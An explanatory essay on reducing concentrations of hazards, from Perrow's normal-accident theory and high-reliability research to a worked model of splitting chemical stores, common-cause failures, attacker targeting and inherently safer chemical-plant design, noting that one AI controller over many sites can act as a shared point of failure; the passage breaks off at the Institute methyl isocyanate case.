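# Reducing the concentration of vulnerable targets in AI-run infrastructure

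## From preventing accidents to limiting what they can destroy

Deconcentration is an approach to disaster policy that aims to limit how much a single failure or attack can destroy. Most safety work tries to prevent accidents or to rescue people after they happen. Alongside that work, deconcentration reduces how much is at risk in any one place. For example, a chemical plant keeps less chlorine on hand, a city stops building on its flood plain, or a utility puts its reactors on several sites instead of one. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the general case for it in 2007 under the slogan "shrink the targets". He used "target" to mean anything that a natural disaster, accident or attack can strike.

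Infrastructure has mostly become more concentrated, because large plants and shared suppliers tend to be cheaper. Software can also concentrate control, because one company's AI system may make every decision about equipment that is spread across many places. Whether dividing the equipment still helps in that case depends on why division was supposed to help. Perrow's reasons go back to a theory of accidents from the early 1980s.

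### Normal accidents

After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a US government commission asked Perrow to help with its investigation. He had never worked on industrial accidents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Perrow blamed the structure of the system, whereas investigators at the time usually blamed a faulty machine or a careless operator. He explained his reasoning in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

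*Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, a post by the blogger Jason Collins, quotes at length the book's account of an airliner fire that involved a coffee maker. The plane was flying over Iowa at night when a bundle of wires chafed in the service area. Normally, when two bare wires touch, a fuse blows and nothing more happens. This time, one wire shorted to the coffee maker, which sent a much larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off several other wires. A circuit breaker in the luggage compartment should have cut the power but did not, though it worked in later tests. Some of the wires ran to the cockpit, and no warning lights came on. The crew put the fire out, but it reignited twice during the descent. They could not dump fuel, so they landed 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps, reverse thrust or antiskid braking. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the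 plane ran off the end of the runway, but everyone got out.

Perrow identified two properties in cases like this, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that are hard to see at the time. No designer thinks of a coffee maker as connected to the landing flaps, yet a fault at the coffee maker left the crew without the flaps. A system is tightly coupled when it has no slack, so a failure in one part reaches the rest before anyone can intervene. An aircraft at 35,000 feet cannot pause while its crew work out what is wrong. When a system has both properties, Perrow expected small failures to combine, sooner or later, into an accident that no one foresaw and no one could stop. He called this a normal accident, meaning that the design makes it unavoidable, though it may still be very rare.

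Perrow thought the obvious response, adding backups and alarms, often made things worse, since every safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

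Reorganising the staff does not solve the problem either. Operators on the spot need the freedom to act at once because nobody can predict the interactions, but someone at the centre also has to coordinate the parts because each quickly affects the others. Ohio University's *Book Review*, written for a course that used *Normal Accidents*, presents these as conflicting demands with no ready resolution, since an organisation that suits one will serve the other badly.

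Perrow's advice in 1984 depended on how much an accident could destroy. He argued that society should abandon technologies whose possible catastrophes were too great, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Where the benefits were large enough, people should keep making improvements and accept that accidents would still happen. Some systems could also be redesigned as modules, which can fail, or which operators can cut off, without bringing down the rest. When Perrow later described the argument of *Normal Accidents*, he gave modules a large place in it. Collins found that the book itself did not dwell on loosening the coupling, and that in most of its cases this looked difficult.

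Perrow also wavered on whether to abandon nuclear power. At 81, some years before the Fukushima disaster, he told IEEE Spectrum that nuclear plants could be safer than he had thought and that global warming now frightened him more. After Fukushima he again argued that existing plants should close unless someone could modularise or decentralise them.

### Shrinking the targets

Perrow, in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), widened the subject from accidents in complex technology to all disasters, whatever their cause. Governments had three strategies: preventing disasters, limiting the damage through measures such as building codes, and responding afterwards. He wanted to keep all three but expected them to fall short, for reasons that have little to do with complexity. American emergency services could barely cope with a routine fire or flood, and they failed badly when Hurricane Katrina struck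 New Orleans in 2005. Officials often did not enforce building codes or use evacuation plans. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, had been a model organisation in the 1990s, but the government then moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security, cut its budget for natural disasters and filled it with inexperienced political appointees.

Perrow's general explanation was that an organisation is a tool that people can use for ends other than its official ones. Regulation can only partly limit this. He concluded that if reform will have limited success, "we should attend to reducing the damage that organizations can do" (quoted in a review in American Scientist, 2008).

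He sorted the dangerous concentrations into three kinds. (A concentration, for present purposes, is a large share of hazardous energy, people, demand or control in one place or under one organisation.)

Concentrations of energy include explosives, toxic chemicals, dry forest and the water behind dams. Perrow's favourite example was the 90-ton railway tank car of chlorine that passes through American cities every day. In the book he wrote that a release could endanger up to seven million people, but in an article for Communications of the ACM he gave the figure as a million, citing official estimates. Both figures are for people in danger, not expected deaths, and the gap between them is a reason to treat either as a rough upper bound.

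Perrow's examples of concentrated populations came from flood plains and coasts. New Orleans had about 450,000 inhabitants before Hurricane Katrina. He argued that if the city were rebuilt on its higher ground at a third of that size, it could remain one of the largest US ports, need fewer levees and be much easier to evacuate. The authorities around St. Louis were still promoting dense settlement on the flood plain, even though the area floods repeatedly.

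The remaining kind of concentration, that of economic and political power, is the least like a physical target. Perrow used the airlines as a small example. Deregulation under President Carter first brought more carriers and lower fares. From the 1990s the industry consolidated, and the surviving airlines routed passengers through a few hub airports. As a result, a computer breakdown or false alarm at one hub could halt travel across whole sections of the country. He made a similar complaint about the dominance of one company's operating system.

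In Perrow's account, the three kinds reinforce one another. Powerful firms win deregulation, deregulation lets them store and ship more hazardous material in bulk, and that material tends to be where people live. He held that smaller targets would reduce losses from storms, floods, fires, industrial accidents and attacks, and he said he would recommend all his measures even if terrorism disappeared. He did not think every target could shrink, though. People will go on living in earthquake zones, little can be done about dams, and an epidemic can spread through small settlements as well as large ones.

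The reviewer for American Scientist objected that lower density does not reduce vulnerability and only moves it to another place, another time or another part of the economy. That is a fair worry about some of the proposals, since a chlorine train that avoids Baltimore still has to pass through other towns. As a general claim it seems too strong, because a family that moves from ground below sea level to ground above it does not transfer its flood risk to anyone else. Whether a measure reduces vulnerability or only moves it depends largely on what the measure divides or removes.

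Five years later, Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, tried to join the two books through the idea of modularity. He wrote that a modular system makes complexity less interactive and coupling less tight, while a vertically integrated system, in which one organisation runs every stage, does the reverse. His historical example was the nineteenth-century textile industry. In New England, a few giant firms owned the mills, the water supply that drove them and the towns around them. These firms were very efficient but vulnerable to downturns, fires and floods. Philadelphia's industry was about the same size but consisted of small family firms. When one of them ran out of orders, its workers moved to a neighbouring firm.

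Perrow read the financial crisis of 2008 the same way. American rules had kept commercial and investment banking apart since the 1930s, which made the system somewhat modular. In 1999 the government let firms combine the two again, and risky investment banking came to dominate safe commercial banking. On this account, concentration exposes more to any one failure and removes boundaries that might have stopped it from spreading. The textile story is weaker evidence than he suggested, though. Both regions went into slow decline near the end of the century, under pressure from foreign competitors and cheaper labour in the southern states, and he does not compare the damage that fires or floods did in each.

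### Failures that good management could have prevented

Perrow wrote in 2012 that neither of the two worst nuclear accidents, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), was a normal accident. In a normal accident, everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. His view of these accidents suggests that *The Next Catastrophe* is more than normal accident theory applied to more things.

His model case was Three Mile Island. As Ohio University's account has it, four things went wrong there in the first thirteen seconds. The pumps in a cooling circuit stopped. The emergency pumps started up against valves that had stayed shut since maintenance two days before. A relief valve stuck open. The control panel showed that valve as closed, because the indicator light registered only that the signal to close had gone out. Nobody could reasonably have expected the operators to know any of this.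 (Even here, someone had forgotten to reopen the valves, so the line between a normal accident and ordinary sloppiness is less clean than the definition suggests.)

Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling contributed to the Fukushima disaster but did not cause it. He said the same of the gas leak at Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and BP's blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, published three weeks after the disaster, Perrow (2011) listed the warnings. A Japanese engineering group had issued one in 2002, and a member of parliament had taken his concerns to Tepco, the plant's owner, at least 20 times in 2003. The plant's engineers had planned for a wave of at most 10.5 feet and thought a 13-foot cliff sufficient, but the wave that came was between 30 and 46 feet. Perrow later noted that Tepco admitted in late 2012 that it had known of the danger and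 chosen to ignore it.

Yet Perrow prescribed the same remedy. Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors on one site, and Tepco planned two more. That exposed all of them to a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once for a shared reason, such as a loss of power. Trouble at one reactor could also have raised radiation too high for staff to monitor the others safely. Perrow argued that if regulators had made Tepco disperse its reactors, the risk would have been far lower, at "some small economic penalty". He gave no figure for the penalty, which leaves a gap in his case. But his argument requires only that organisations in charge of large hazards sometimes fail, for whatever reason, and that less is lost when the target is smaller. It holds even if the accident was foreseeable and the system could be understood.

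This matters because normal accident theory has serious critics. Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that it covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), add that its predictions are wrong. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners crashed very rarely. He placed manufacturing among the least dangerous systems, although refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Someone who accepts these criticisms can still favour smaller targets. If anything, the refineries support Perrow's later case, since they combine large stores of hazardous material with frequent, ordinary accidents.

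There is also decent evidence for the weaker premise. "Normalization of deviance" is the process by which an organisation breaks a safety rule, suffers no disaster, and gradually comes to treat the breach as standard practice. The idea comes from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* shuttle disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which extends the idea to companies that build AI, cites a systematic review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The reviewers found this kind of drift in all five industries. This shows that drift is widespread, but not that every organisation drifts or how often drift ends in disaster.

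### The reply from high-reliability research

The weaker premise gives less support for breaking up large sites. No manager could have prevented an accident that is normal in Perrow's sense, but better management might have prevented one caused by bad management. In that case, the sensible course could be to run large sites well instead of breaking them up.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, had been collecting evidence for something like this since the mid-1980s. They and the psychologist Karl Weick, who soon joined them, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work but hardly ever had a serious accident. They began with the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*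 describes the habits these organisations shared: continuous training, several channels for urgent information, a second crew member who watches the first, and a rule that in an emergency decisions pass to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, the Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) granted that Perrow's idea of accidents as normal seems well grounded in both experience and theory. But they claimed that some organisations escape the pattern.

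Those organisations may be of limited use as a model for others. Leveson and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. An aircraft carrier's crew in peacetime can delay a landing or divert a plane. These organisations also had stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was their main purpose or close to it. A chemical company, by contrast, has to make a profit and change its processes to keep up with competitors. The air traffic case supports Perrow's advice about modules better than it supports the idea that good habits can make up for a tightly coupled design.

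Leveson and colleagues leave Diablo Canyon out of their list of the systems the Berkeley group studied. It is the harder case for Perrow, because a power reactor is exactly the sort of system he had in mind. But serious reactor accidents are so rare that one plant's clean record proves little, and Roberts acknowledges the method's limits. The researchers chose organisations because they were already reliable, looked only at subunits of larger bodies, and arrived after each had spent many years reaching that standard. Roberts also lists the gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, among the failures of reliability. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran Diablo Canyon, owned that pipeline too, so the care taken at one unit evidently did not extend to the whole company.

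The reply therefore weakens the case for deconcentration at particular sites, but not very much in general. Some organisations can keep a dangerous operation safe for decades, but a government that licenses hundreds of chemical plants cannot count on all of them to do so, and the loss when one fails still depends on how much it held. The reply is also a reason for caution about breaking up a well-run site. If reliability takes many years to build, handing the pieces to inexperienced operators could lose that reliability.

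Leveson and colleagues are closer to Perrow than their criticism suggests. They argue that backups and protective devices are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. In their view, the best methods remove or reduce the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or by decoupling the parts. They present this as an answer to the pessimism of *Normal Accidents*, but much of it agrees with *The Next Catastrophe*.

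### Four meanings of deconcentration

In *Book Review*, the security scholar Paul Stockton (2007) admired *The Next Catastrophe* but complained that it takes "a bit of digging" to work out what Perrow meant by shrinking targets, because many of the proposals are only loosely about target size. Among those that clearly are, Stockton singles out having fewer people on flood plains, keeping smaller stores of hazardous material, and sending smaller chemical shipments on routes that avoid large cities. He notes that the federal plan for freight rail security included none of the rail measures and instead proposed to guard the tank cars better and move them along faster. Other recommendations, such as breaking the dominance of one operating system or changing how candidates pay for election campaigns, don't make any particular target smaller.

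Much of the confusion comes from using "deconcentration" for four different changes, each of which can happen without the others. It can mean reducing the hazard by keeping a smaller or less toxic stock, spreading the same total over more sites, dividing ownership among more owners, or dividing control so that no one person, office or program directs the whole.

| Change | Example | What can stay concentrated |
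|---|---|---|
| Less hazard | A chemical plant keeps a smaller or less toxic stock | Ownership and control of the plant |
| More sites | Tepco spreads Fukushima's six reactors along the coast | The owner, its head office and the reactor design |
| More owners | Antitrust action breaks up the nuclear industry | Each plant, at its full size |
| More separate controllers | Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors | Ownership, since one federal agency runs the system |

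Perrow moved between these meanings with little warning. In Communications of the ACM he wrote that nuclear plants cannot be deconcentrated or downsized, but that antitrust law could deconcentrate the industry and so reduce its political power. Weaker companies would then face stricter regulators. That may well be right, but it would only help prevent accidents. A meltdown at any given plant would do as much damage as before. This approach also relies on better regulation, and Perrow wanted to shrink targets because regulation has limits.

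A similar doubt applies to the Philadelphia textile firms, which Perrow mentions rented "rooms with power". If that means several firms shared a mill building and its engine, one fire could have ruined them all, even though they had separate owners.

Separate control is the meaning Perrow developed least, and it matters most once software runs the equipment. If Tepco had built its six reactors far apart along the coast, one wave could hardly have crippled them all, but the same head office would still have decided which tsunami warnings to take seriously. If one AI system operated all six, a single error in it could affect every site at once, however far apart they were.

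## How dividing a hazard changes the likelihood and size of losses

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much dividing a hazard still helps when one error can reach every site. It starts with the case where the sites share nothing.

### One site or ten

Let H be the total hazard, such as the tonnes of chlorine stored across a region. Each site has a probability p of an accident in any year, and an accident involving a quantity q does damage of c × q^a. The constant c only sets the units, such as dollars or deaths. The exponent a determines how fast damage grows with size. If the quantity doubles, the damage doubles when a is 1, quadruples when a is 2, and rises by about 40% when a is 0.5.

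With everything on one site, the expected loss (the average per year over a very long run) is the probability of an accident times the damage it does:

p × c × H^a

Now split H equally among k sites. Each holds H/k, so an accident at one of them does damage of c × (H/k)^a, but there are k places where an accident can happen. The expected loss becomes:

k × p × c × (H/k)^a = p × c × H^a × k^(1−a)

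Division therefore multiplies the expected loss by k^(1−a). This lowers the expected loss when a is above 1, raises it when a is below 1, and leaves it unchanged when a is exactly 1.

Suppose p is 1%, k is 10 and a is 2, and an accident involving the whole stock would do $100 million of damage. If one site holds the whole stock, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If the stock is divided equally among ten sites, an accident at one of them would do a hundredth of the damage, or $1 million, so the expected loss across all ten is $100,000 a year.

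Accidents also become much more common. Avoiding an accident for a year now requires all ten sites to stay safe, so the chance of at least one accident rises from 1% to 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). The owner goes from about one accident a century to about one a decade, each doing a hundredth as much damage as before. The owner would lose everything only if all ten sites had separate accidents in the same year, which is so unlikely that it can be ignored.

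If *a* were 1, each small accident would cost $10 million and the expected loss would stay at $1 million a year. If *a* were 0.5, each small accident would cost about $32 million, and dividing the stock would more than triple the expected loss.

### How fast damage grows with size

There are good reasons to expect *a* to be above 1 in some cases. A small chlorine leak may thin out before it reaches the nearest house, and a local fire brigade can put out a small fire. If one plant in ten stops, its customers can buy from the other nine, but if all ten stop, they have no other supplier. Some models of blackouts assume that the cost grows with the square of the power lost.

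The area damaged by an explosion, by contrast, grows more slowly than the mass that explodes. The reach of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the mass, so ten times the explosive damages only about 4.6 times the area. If people live evenly spread around the site, the exponent a, which relates losses to mass, would be about two-thirds.

Historical data on fires and explosions suggest an even lower exponent. Najjar (2007), in *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities due to chemical hazards*, took 101 accidents for which the mass of material was known, grouped them by mass, and fitted a curve to the group averages. Deaths per tonne scaled with mass to the power −0.68, so deaths per accident scaled with mass to the power 0.32, rising from roughly five for ten tonnes to roughly ten for 100 tonnes. With an exponent of 0.32, the formula gives ten separate stores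 nearly five times the expected deaths of a single large one.

This figure is shaky, though it would badly weaken the case for dividing chemical stores if it were correct. Najjar suspects that small accidents often go unrecorded unless they kill someone, which makes small quantities look deadlier than they are. The curve also doesn't account for how many people lived nearby, which can matter more than the tonnage. Najjar's data include 18 storage accidents of known mass, which killed 824 people. Two of them, in Cleveland in 1944 and Mexico City in 1984, killed 778, and both plants stood in densely populated areas. Even so, these data don't support an a of 2 for fires and explosions, so the worked example can't serve as an estimate for a fuel depot.

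Reducing the total stock is a much more reliable way to lower the expected loss than dividing the same stock, because it works whenever a is above zero. Even with Najjar's exponent, halving a site's stock would cut the expected deaths there by about a fifth.

Bernechea, Zamarripa and Arnaldos report a result more favourable to division in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Hazardous Substance Storage Facilities*. They modelled 19 tonnes of chlorine stored 300 metres from houses with 18 inhabitants, and the risk kept falling as they split the stock among more tanks, up to seven. They preferred three tanks once they counted the cost. A tank's cost rises only with about the square root of its volume, so several small tanks cost more than one big tank of the same total capacity.

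However, for each design they counted only the risk from the riskiest tank, not the total from all tanks. Division lowers the risk from any single tank whenever a is above zero, so their method would favour division for almost any hazard. Adding up the risks from seven equal tanks would make their figure for the seven-tank design seven times higher.

### Failures that strike every site

So far we have assumed that the sites fail independently. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides the shared cause of a common-cause failure into a root cause, which is why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which is why several items failed together. Rausand identifies coupling factors by looking for similarities between the items, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

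Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, the model assigns a fixed share, b, of each component's failures to common causes and treats the rest as independent. It also assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail.

Applied to the divided hazard, each site has accidents of its own with probability (1−b)p, and an event that strikes all the sites has probability bp. If that shared event does as much damage as an accident at the old undivided site, the expected loss relative to one site is about:

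(1−b) × k^(1−a) + b

It is approximate because it ignores separate accidents that coincide by chance. More sites can shrink the first term towards zero when a is above 1, but they don't change the second. The expected loss therefore never falls below b times the original.

With b at 0.1, the ten sites in the example look like this:

| | One site | Ten independent sites | Ten sites, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
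| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| Chance of some accident in a year | 1% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Damage from an accident at one site | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of losing everything in a year | 1% | practically zero | 0.1% |

The expected loss is 19% of the original, and more than half of it now comes from an event that happens about once in a thousand years. Going from ten sites to 100 would reduce the expected loss only to about 11% of the original. Either halving b or doubling the number of sites to twenty would reduce it to 14.5%. Once a hazard is spread over ten sites, making the sites less alike may well be cheaper than building more.

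The value of 0.1 is conventional. Jones (2025) of NASA, in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, writes that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that a third or fourth identical backup usually adds little. Jones is writing about backup equipment, where any one unit can do the job. For chemical depots or data centres in different towns, b could be much lower, or much higher if the same software runs them all.

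When b is 1, every accident strikes all ten sites. The formula then gives 1, which means that dividing the equipment has achieved nothing. A central controller might still be worth having if it prevented enough accidents. In the example, it would have to cut the yearly chance of an accident at each site from 1% to 0.19%, a reduction of about four-fifths, to match ten separately run sites with a b of 0.1. The required reduction would be smaller if a were closer to 1.

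Two of the model's assumptions probably make shared failures look worse than they are. The first is that a common cause always hits every site. Rausand distinguishes complete failures from partial ones, in which several items fail but not all. If each shared event hit five of the ten sites, and such events still caused a tenth of each site's accidents, the expected loss would be 14% of the original instead of 19%.

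The other assumption is that ten simultaneous small accidents do as much damage as one big one. If chlorine tanks in ten distant towns leaked on the same day, each cloud would harm only its own town, and the total damage would be about $10 million, not $100 million. The expected loss would then be the same as for independent sites. A loss of $100 million is more plausible when the sites back one another up, as power stations do, or when they all depend on the same emergency services or spare parts.

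Sites that are too close together can also fail together through a cascade, in which one accident sets off the next. Bernechea and Arnaldos, in *Design Optimization of Storage Facilities Taking Into Account the Domino Effect*, modelled 50 tonnes of propane on a plot of 1,200 square metres, split among one to six tanks. Their measure of risk was lowest with five tanks and rose sharply with six. The sixth tank left so little space that a jet of flame from a small hole in one tank could reach its neighbour and make it release all its propane. This mattered a great deal because, in the figures they used, small leaks are twenty times as common as the sudden loss of a whole tank. Their measure counted only the riskiest tank, so the best number may be lower than five. Still, the jump at six suggests that dividing a hazard within one site can create a risk of cascades that dividing it among distant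 sites would not.

### Worse-run sites and extra journeys

The formula also assumes that small and large sites are equally likely to have an accident. A small site may be more likely to have one if ten small operators cannot each afford the training and experienced staff of one large operator. In the example, with b at 0.1, division would keep its advantage until accidents of every kind became about five times as frequent. At that rate, the chance of an accident somewhere in any year would be nearly 40%.

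That margin depends heavily on a. If a were 1.2 instead of 2, a rise of only 50% in the accident rate would cancel the benefit. So the warning from high-reliability research, that good operation takes years to develop and may be lost in a break-up, matters most where damage grows roughly in proportion to size.

Small sites could also have fewer accidents. If most accidents happen during deliveries, a site that handles a tenth of the material might have a tenth of the accidents. Division would then lower the expected loss for any a above zero, because the total number of accidents would stay the same while each became smaller. Both tank studies instead use standard figures that give each pressure vessel the same chance of failure whatever its size, which is reasonable for a tank that simply stands there but less so for a busy depot.

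If one factory supplies ten depots, somebody also has to drive the material to each of them. In Najjar's collection of 119 toxic releases between 1914 and 1999, 42% happened in transport and 16% in storage. These shares don't show whether transport or storage is more dangerous per tonne, because we don't know how much material was being moved and how much was in tanks. Chlorine accidents at fixed storage tanks tended to kill more people per tonne released than those involving rail tank cars and pipelines, possibly because fewer people were nearby when a train or pipeline leaked.

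In the example, division saves $810,000 a year. If each lorry carried as much as one site holds and a road accident cost the same $1 million, extra deliveries would have to cause about four accidents every five years to cancel that saving. When a is 1, division saves nothing, so any extra transport makes it a net loss. If each small site can make what it needs on the spot, however, division reduces transport.

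### When an attacker chooses the target

Unlike an accident, an attacker may seek out the most valuable site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models this problem using game theory. A defender decides how much to spend on protecting each of several targets, without knowing which the attacker values most. The attacker sees the defences and strikes the one target with the highest value to the attacker multiplied by the chance of success.

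Protecting one target therefore makes an attack on the others more likely. A target can be too secure if its defences push the attacker towards a more valuable one. In that case the defender would do better to weaken those defences, even if the money saved were wasted.

Bier then increases the number of targets. If the defender cannot tell which of N targets the attacker prefers, each has a 1/N chance of being the preferred one. As N grows, protecting a target costs the same but is less likely to matter, and with enough targets the defender does best to protect none of them. Bier gives the example of a country with one large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. Even an attacker who is indifferent between the large system and a small one is unlikely to pick any particular small system. Bier concludes that small targets "may be inherently more secure than large ones".

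That is true for each town, but in the basic model the attacker still strikes somewhere, so small targets help the country by reducing the loss. Ten sites have ten chances of an accident, but having ten sites does not create more attacks by someone who can strike only once. If the yearly chance of a successful attack stays at 1%, division multiplies the expected loss by k^(−a), which is below 1 for any a above zero. In the worked example, the expected loss from attack falls from $1 million a year to $10,000. Even with Najjar's exponent of 0.32, it falls by about half. The case for division is therefore much stronger against a lone attacker than against accidents.

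Bier also considers attackers who could lose money or face retaliation, and who attack only if the expected reward outweighs those risks. Dividing a large target should deter some of them from attacking at all, since no single site would offer much reward.

The comparison also depends on how well each site is guarded. Suppose security at the large site stops nine attacks out of ten, while the small sites have no security and every attack on them succeeds. Dividing the site then makes a successful attack ten times as likely. With a = 2, the expected loss still falls to a tenth of the original, but with a = 1 it does not fall at all. Hausken and Levitin (2008) model this trade-off in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, where a defender must split one budget between separating the parts of a system and protecting them.

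How evenly the hazard is divided also matters. If one site kept 55% of the stock and nine others held 5% each, the expected loss from independent accidents would still fall by two-thirds. But an attacker would choose the largest site and do about $30 million of damage, instead of the $1 million possible if all ten sites were equal. In a related model, Powell (2009), in *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"*, finds that a defender does best by making the attacker's best option as unrewarding as possible. Powell's defender allocates protection rather than dividing targets, but the same logic suggests breaking up the largest remaining target first.

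Separate owners may spend too much or too little on security. In Bier's model, owners who each protect one target spend more in total than a single defender would, because each gains by diverting the attack to someone else. The extra spending improves security but leaves the owners worse off as a group. With computer viruses, securing one machine also protects everyone it might have infected, so owners tend to rely on others and spend too little.

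The biggest limit on these results is that Bier's attacker can hit only one target. An attacker who can get into software that all the sites share may be able to hit them all at once, so ten sites under one controller are effectively still one target for that attacker. The beta-factor model is a poor guide here because it treats b as a fixed share of failures, while an attacker would deliberately look for the shared part.

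### Accepting more accidents to avoid the worst one

When a is 1 and the sites are independent, dividing the hazard doesn't change the expected loss. One site has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million, while ten sites together have a 9.6% chance of losing $10 million or, rarely, more. Many people would still choose the ten sites. A company with $50 million in reserve can survive a $10 million loss but not a $100 million one, and a region's hospitals may be able to treat ten burns patients at once but not a hundred.

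These are good reasons to think that a is above 1, because bankruptcy and overwhelmed hospitals are further damage that a full count would include. It is harder to decide whether the worst case should also get extra weight after all the damage is counted.

The main objection to dividing a hazard is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose one large store has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, and each of ten small stores has a 1.2% chance of an accident that kills ten. The large store kills one person a year on average, and the small ones together kill 1.2. Over fifty years, someone who chooses the small stores to rule out the larger accident should expect ten more deaths. It is hard to justify counting those deaths for less because they happened in smaller accidents.

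The choice is also awkward for the official who makes it. Over fifty years, the large store has about a 60% chance of having no accident, while at least one accident among the small stores is almost certain. An official who divides the store will therefore probably have to answer for accidents, and would probably have looked prudent by leaving it alone.

The better argument for dividing a hazard is that the estimated probabilities may be wrong. Nobody can check an estimate of 1% a year for a single site without waiting a very long time, and Perrow argued that the organisations making such estimates are often wrong or have reasons to be optimistic. If the true figure is 5%, the owner of one large store may find out only when it blows up. Ten small stores would have an accident about every two years between them, which would reveal the mistake earlier and with a smaller loss. A store with a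 tenth of the stock also cannot lose more than that tenth, however bad the estimate was. This argument does not assume that a death in a small accident matters less than one in a large accident.

The defence works only if the stores fail separately, so it replaces uncertainty about p with uncertainty about b, which may be no easier to resolve. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) notes that, for software in digital control systems, there is too little operating data to estimate how often copies fail together. Ten sites running the same program could go for years without a shared failure, and that record would be very little help in determining whether b was 0.01 or 0.5.

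## Chemical plants: smaller stores, safer substitutes and shifted risks

Chemical plants can often reduce a hazard outright instead of dividing it among more sites. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, summed up this idea in a 1977 lecture with the phrase, "What you don't have, can't leak." In 1974, an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. The plant made a raw material for nylon by pumping hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a chain of reactors. Only about 6% reacted on each pass and the rest went round again, so the plant always held a large amount. When a temporary pipe between two reactors gave way, tens of tonnes escaped and ignited. Kletz thought engineers put too much effort into containing such stocks and too rarely asked why a plant needed them.

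The amount of a material a plant holds is roughly the rate at which it uses the material multiplied by how long the material stays on site. A plant that uses 10 tons of chlorine a day and keeps nine days' supply holds 90 tons, which is one full railway tank car. Keeping three days' supply instead reduces this to 30 tons without changing the plant's output.

Kletz's idea grew into what engineers call inherently safer design. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the prevention of chemical accidents, and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists four methods:

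- **Minimise:** hold less of the dangerous material.
- **Substitute:** use a less dangerous material.
- **Moderate:** use the same material in a milder form, such as a weaker solution.
- **Simplify:** remove parts and steps that could go wrong. For example, a vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the process can reach doesn't need a relief valve that might stick.

EPA distinguishes these from blast walls, alarms and checklists, which leave the hazard in place and try to control it.

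Minimising couples a plant's parts more tightly, which is a drawback under Perrow's theory. A tank between two units gives the plant slack, because the second unit can run from the tank while staff repair the first. Without the tank, less can leak, but a fault in one unit soon stops or upsets the other. Removing the tank is usually worthwhile if it held a gas that could kill people a mile away, since an interrupted process is a much smaller loss. For less dangerous contents, it may not be.

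### Chlorine at Blue Plains

The Blue Plains plant in Washington, DC, treats the capital's sewage. Until 2001 it disinfected the water with chlorine, which arrived in 90-ton rail cars, and removed the leftover chlorine with sulphur dioxide, another toxic gas. After the attacks of 11 September, its managers hurriedly switched to sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach. In November 2001, the Washington Post reported that the plant had removed up to 900 tons of the two chemicals in about eight weeks.

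Some 1.7 million people lived within reach of the plant's worst-case release. That figure overstates the likely harm, because such estimates count everyone in a circle around the plant, while a gas cloud drifts in only one direction. But the change eliminated the danger of a large chlorine cloud from the site. It was also fairly cheap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2007 that large wastewater plants had spent between about $650,000 and $13 million each on such conversions.

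Many smaller operators did something similar. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) compares two rounds of filings under the EPA's Risk Management Program, which covers sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. In 1999–2000, 15,145 facilities filed. Five years later 12,065 did, and about 10,500 of those had filed before, so roughly 4,600 had left the programme and 1,600 had joined. Many of those that left had cut their stocks, diluted their solutions or replaced chlorine gas.

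Part of this drop may be due to reporting, since some facilities that should have filed probably did not, and facilities differed in how they calculated their stocks. A threshold also encourages changes that do little for safety. For instance, the programme covers ammonia solutions of 20% and above, so suppliers sell a 19% solution, which is hardly less dangerous.

### Methyl isocyanate at Institute

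The other well-documented reduction involved methyl isocyanate (MIC), a chemical used to make some pesticides. It took longer and required harder choices. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of MIC escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The company's sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, which later passed to Bayer, also stored MIC.

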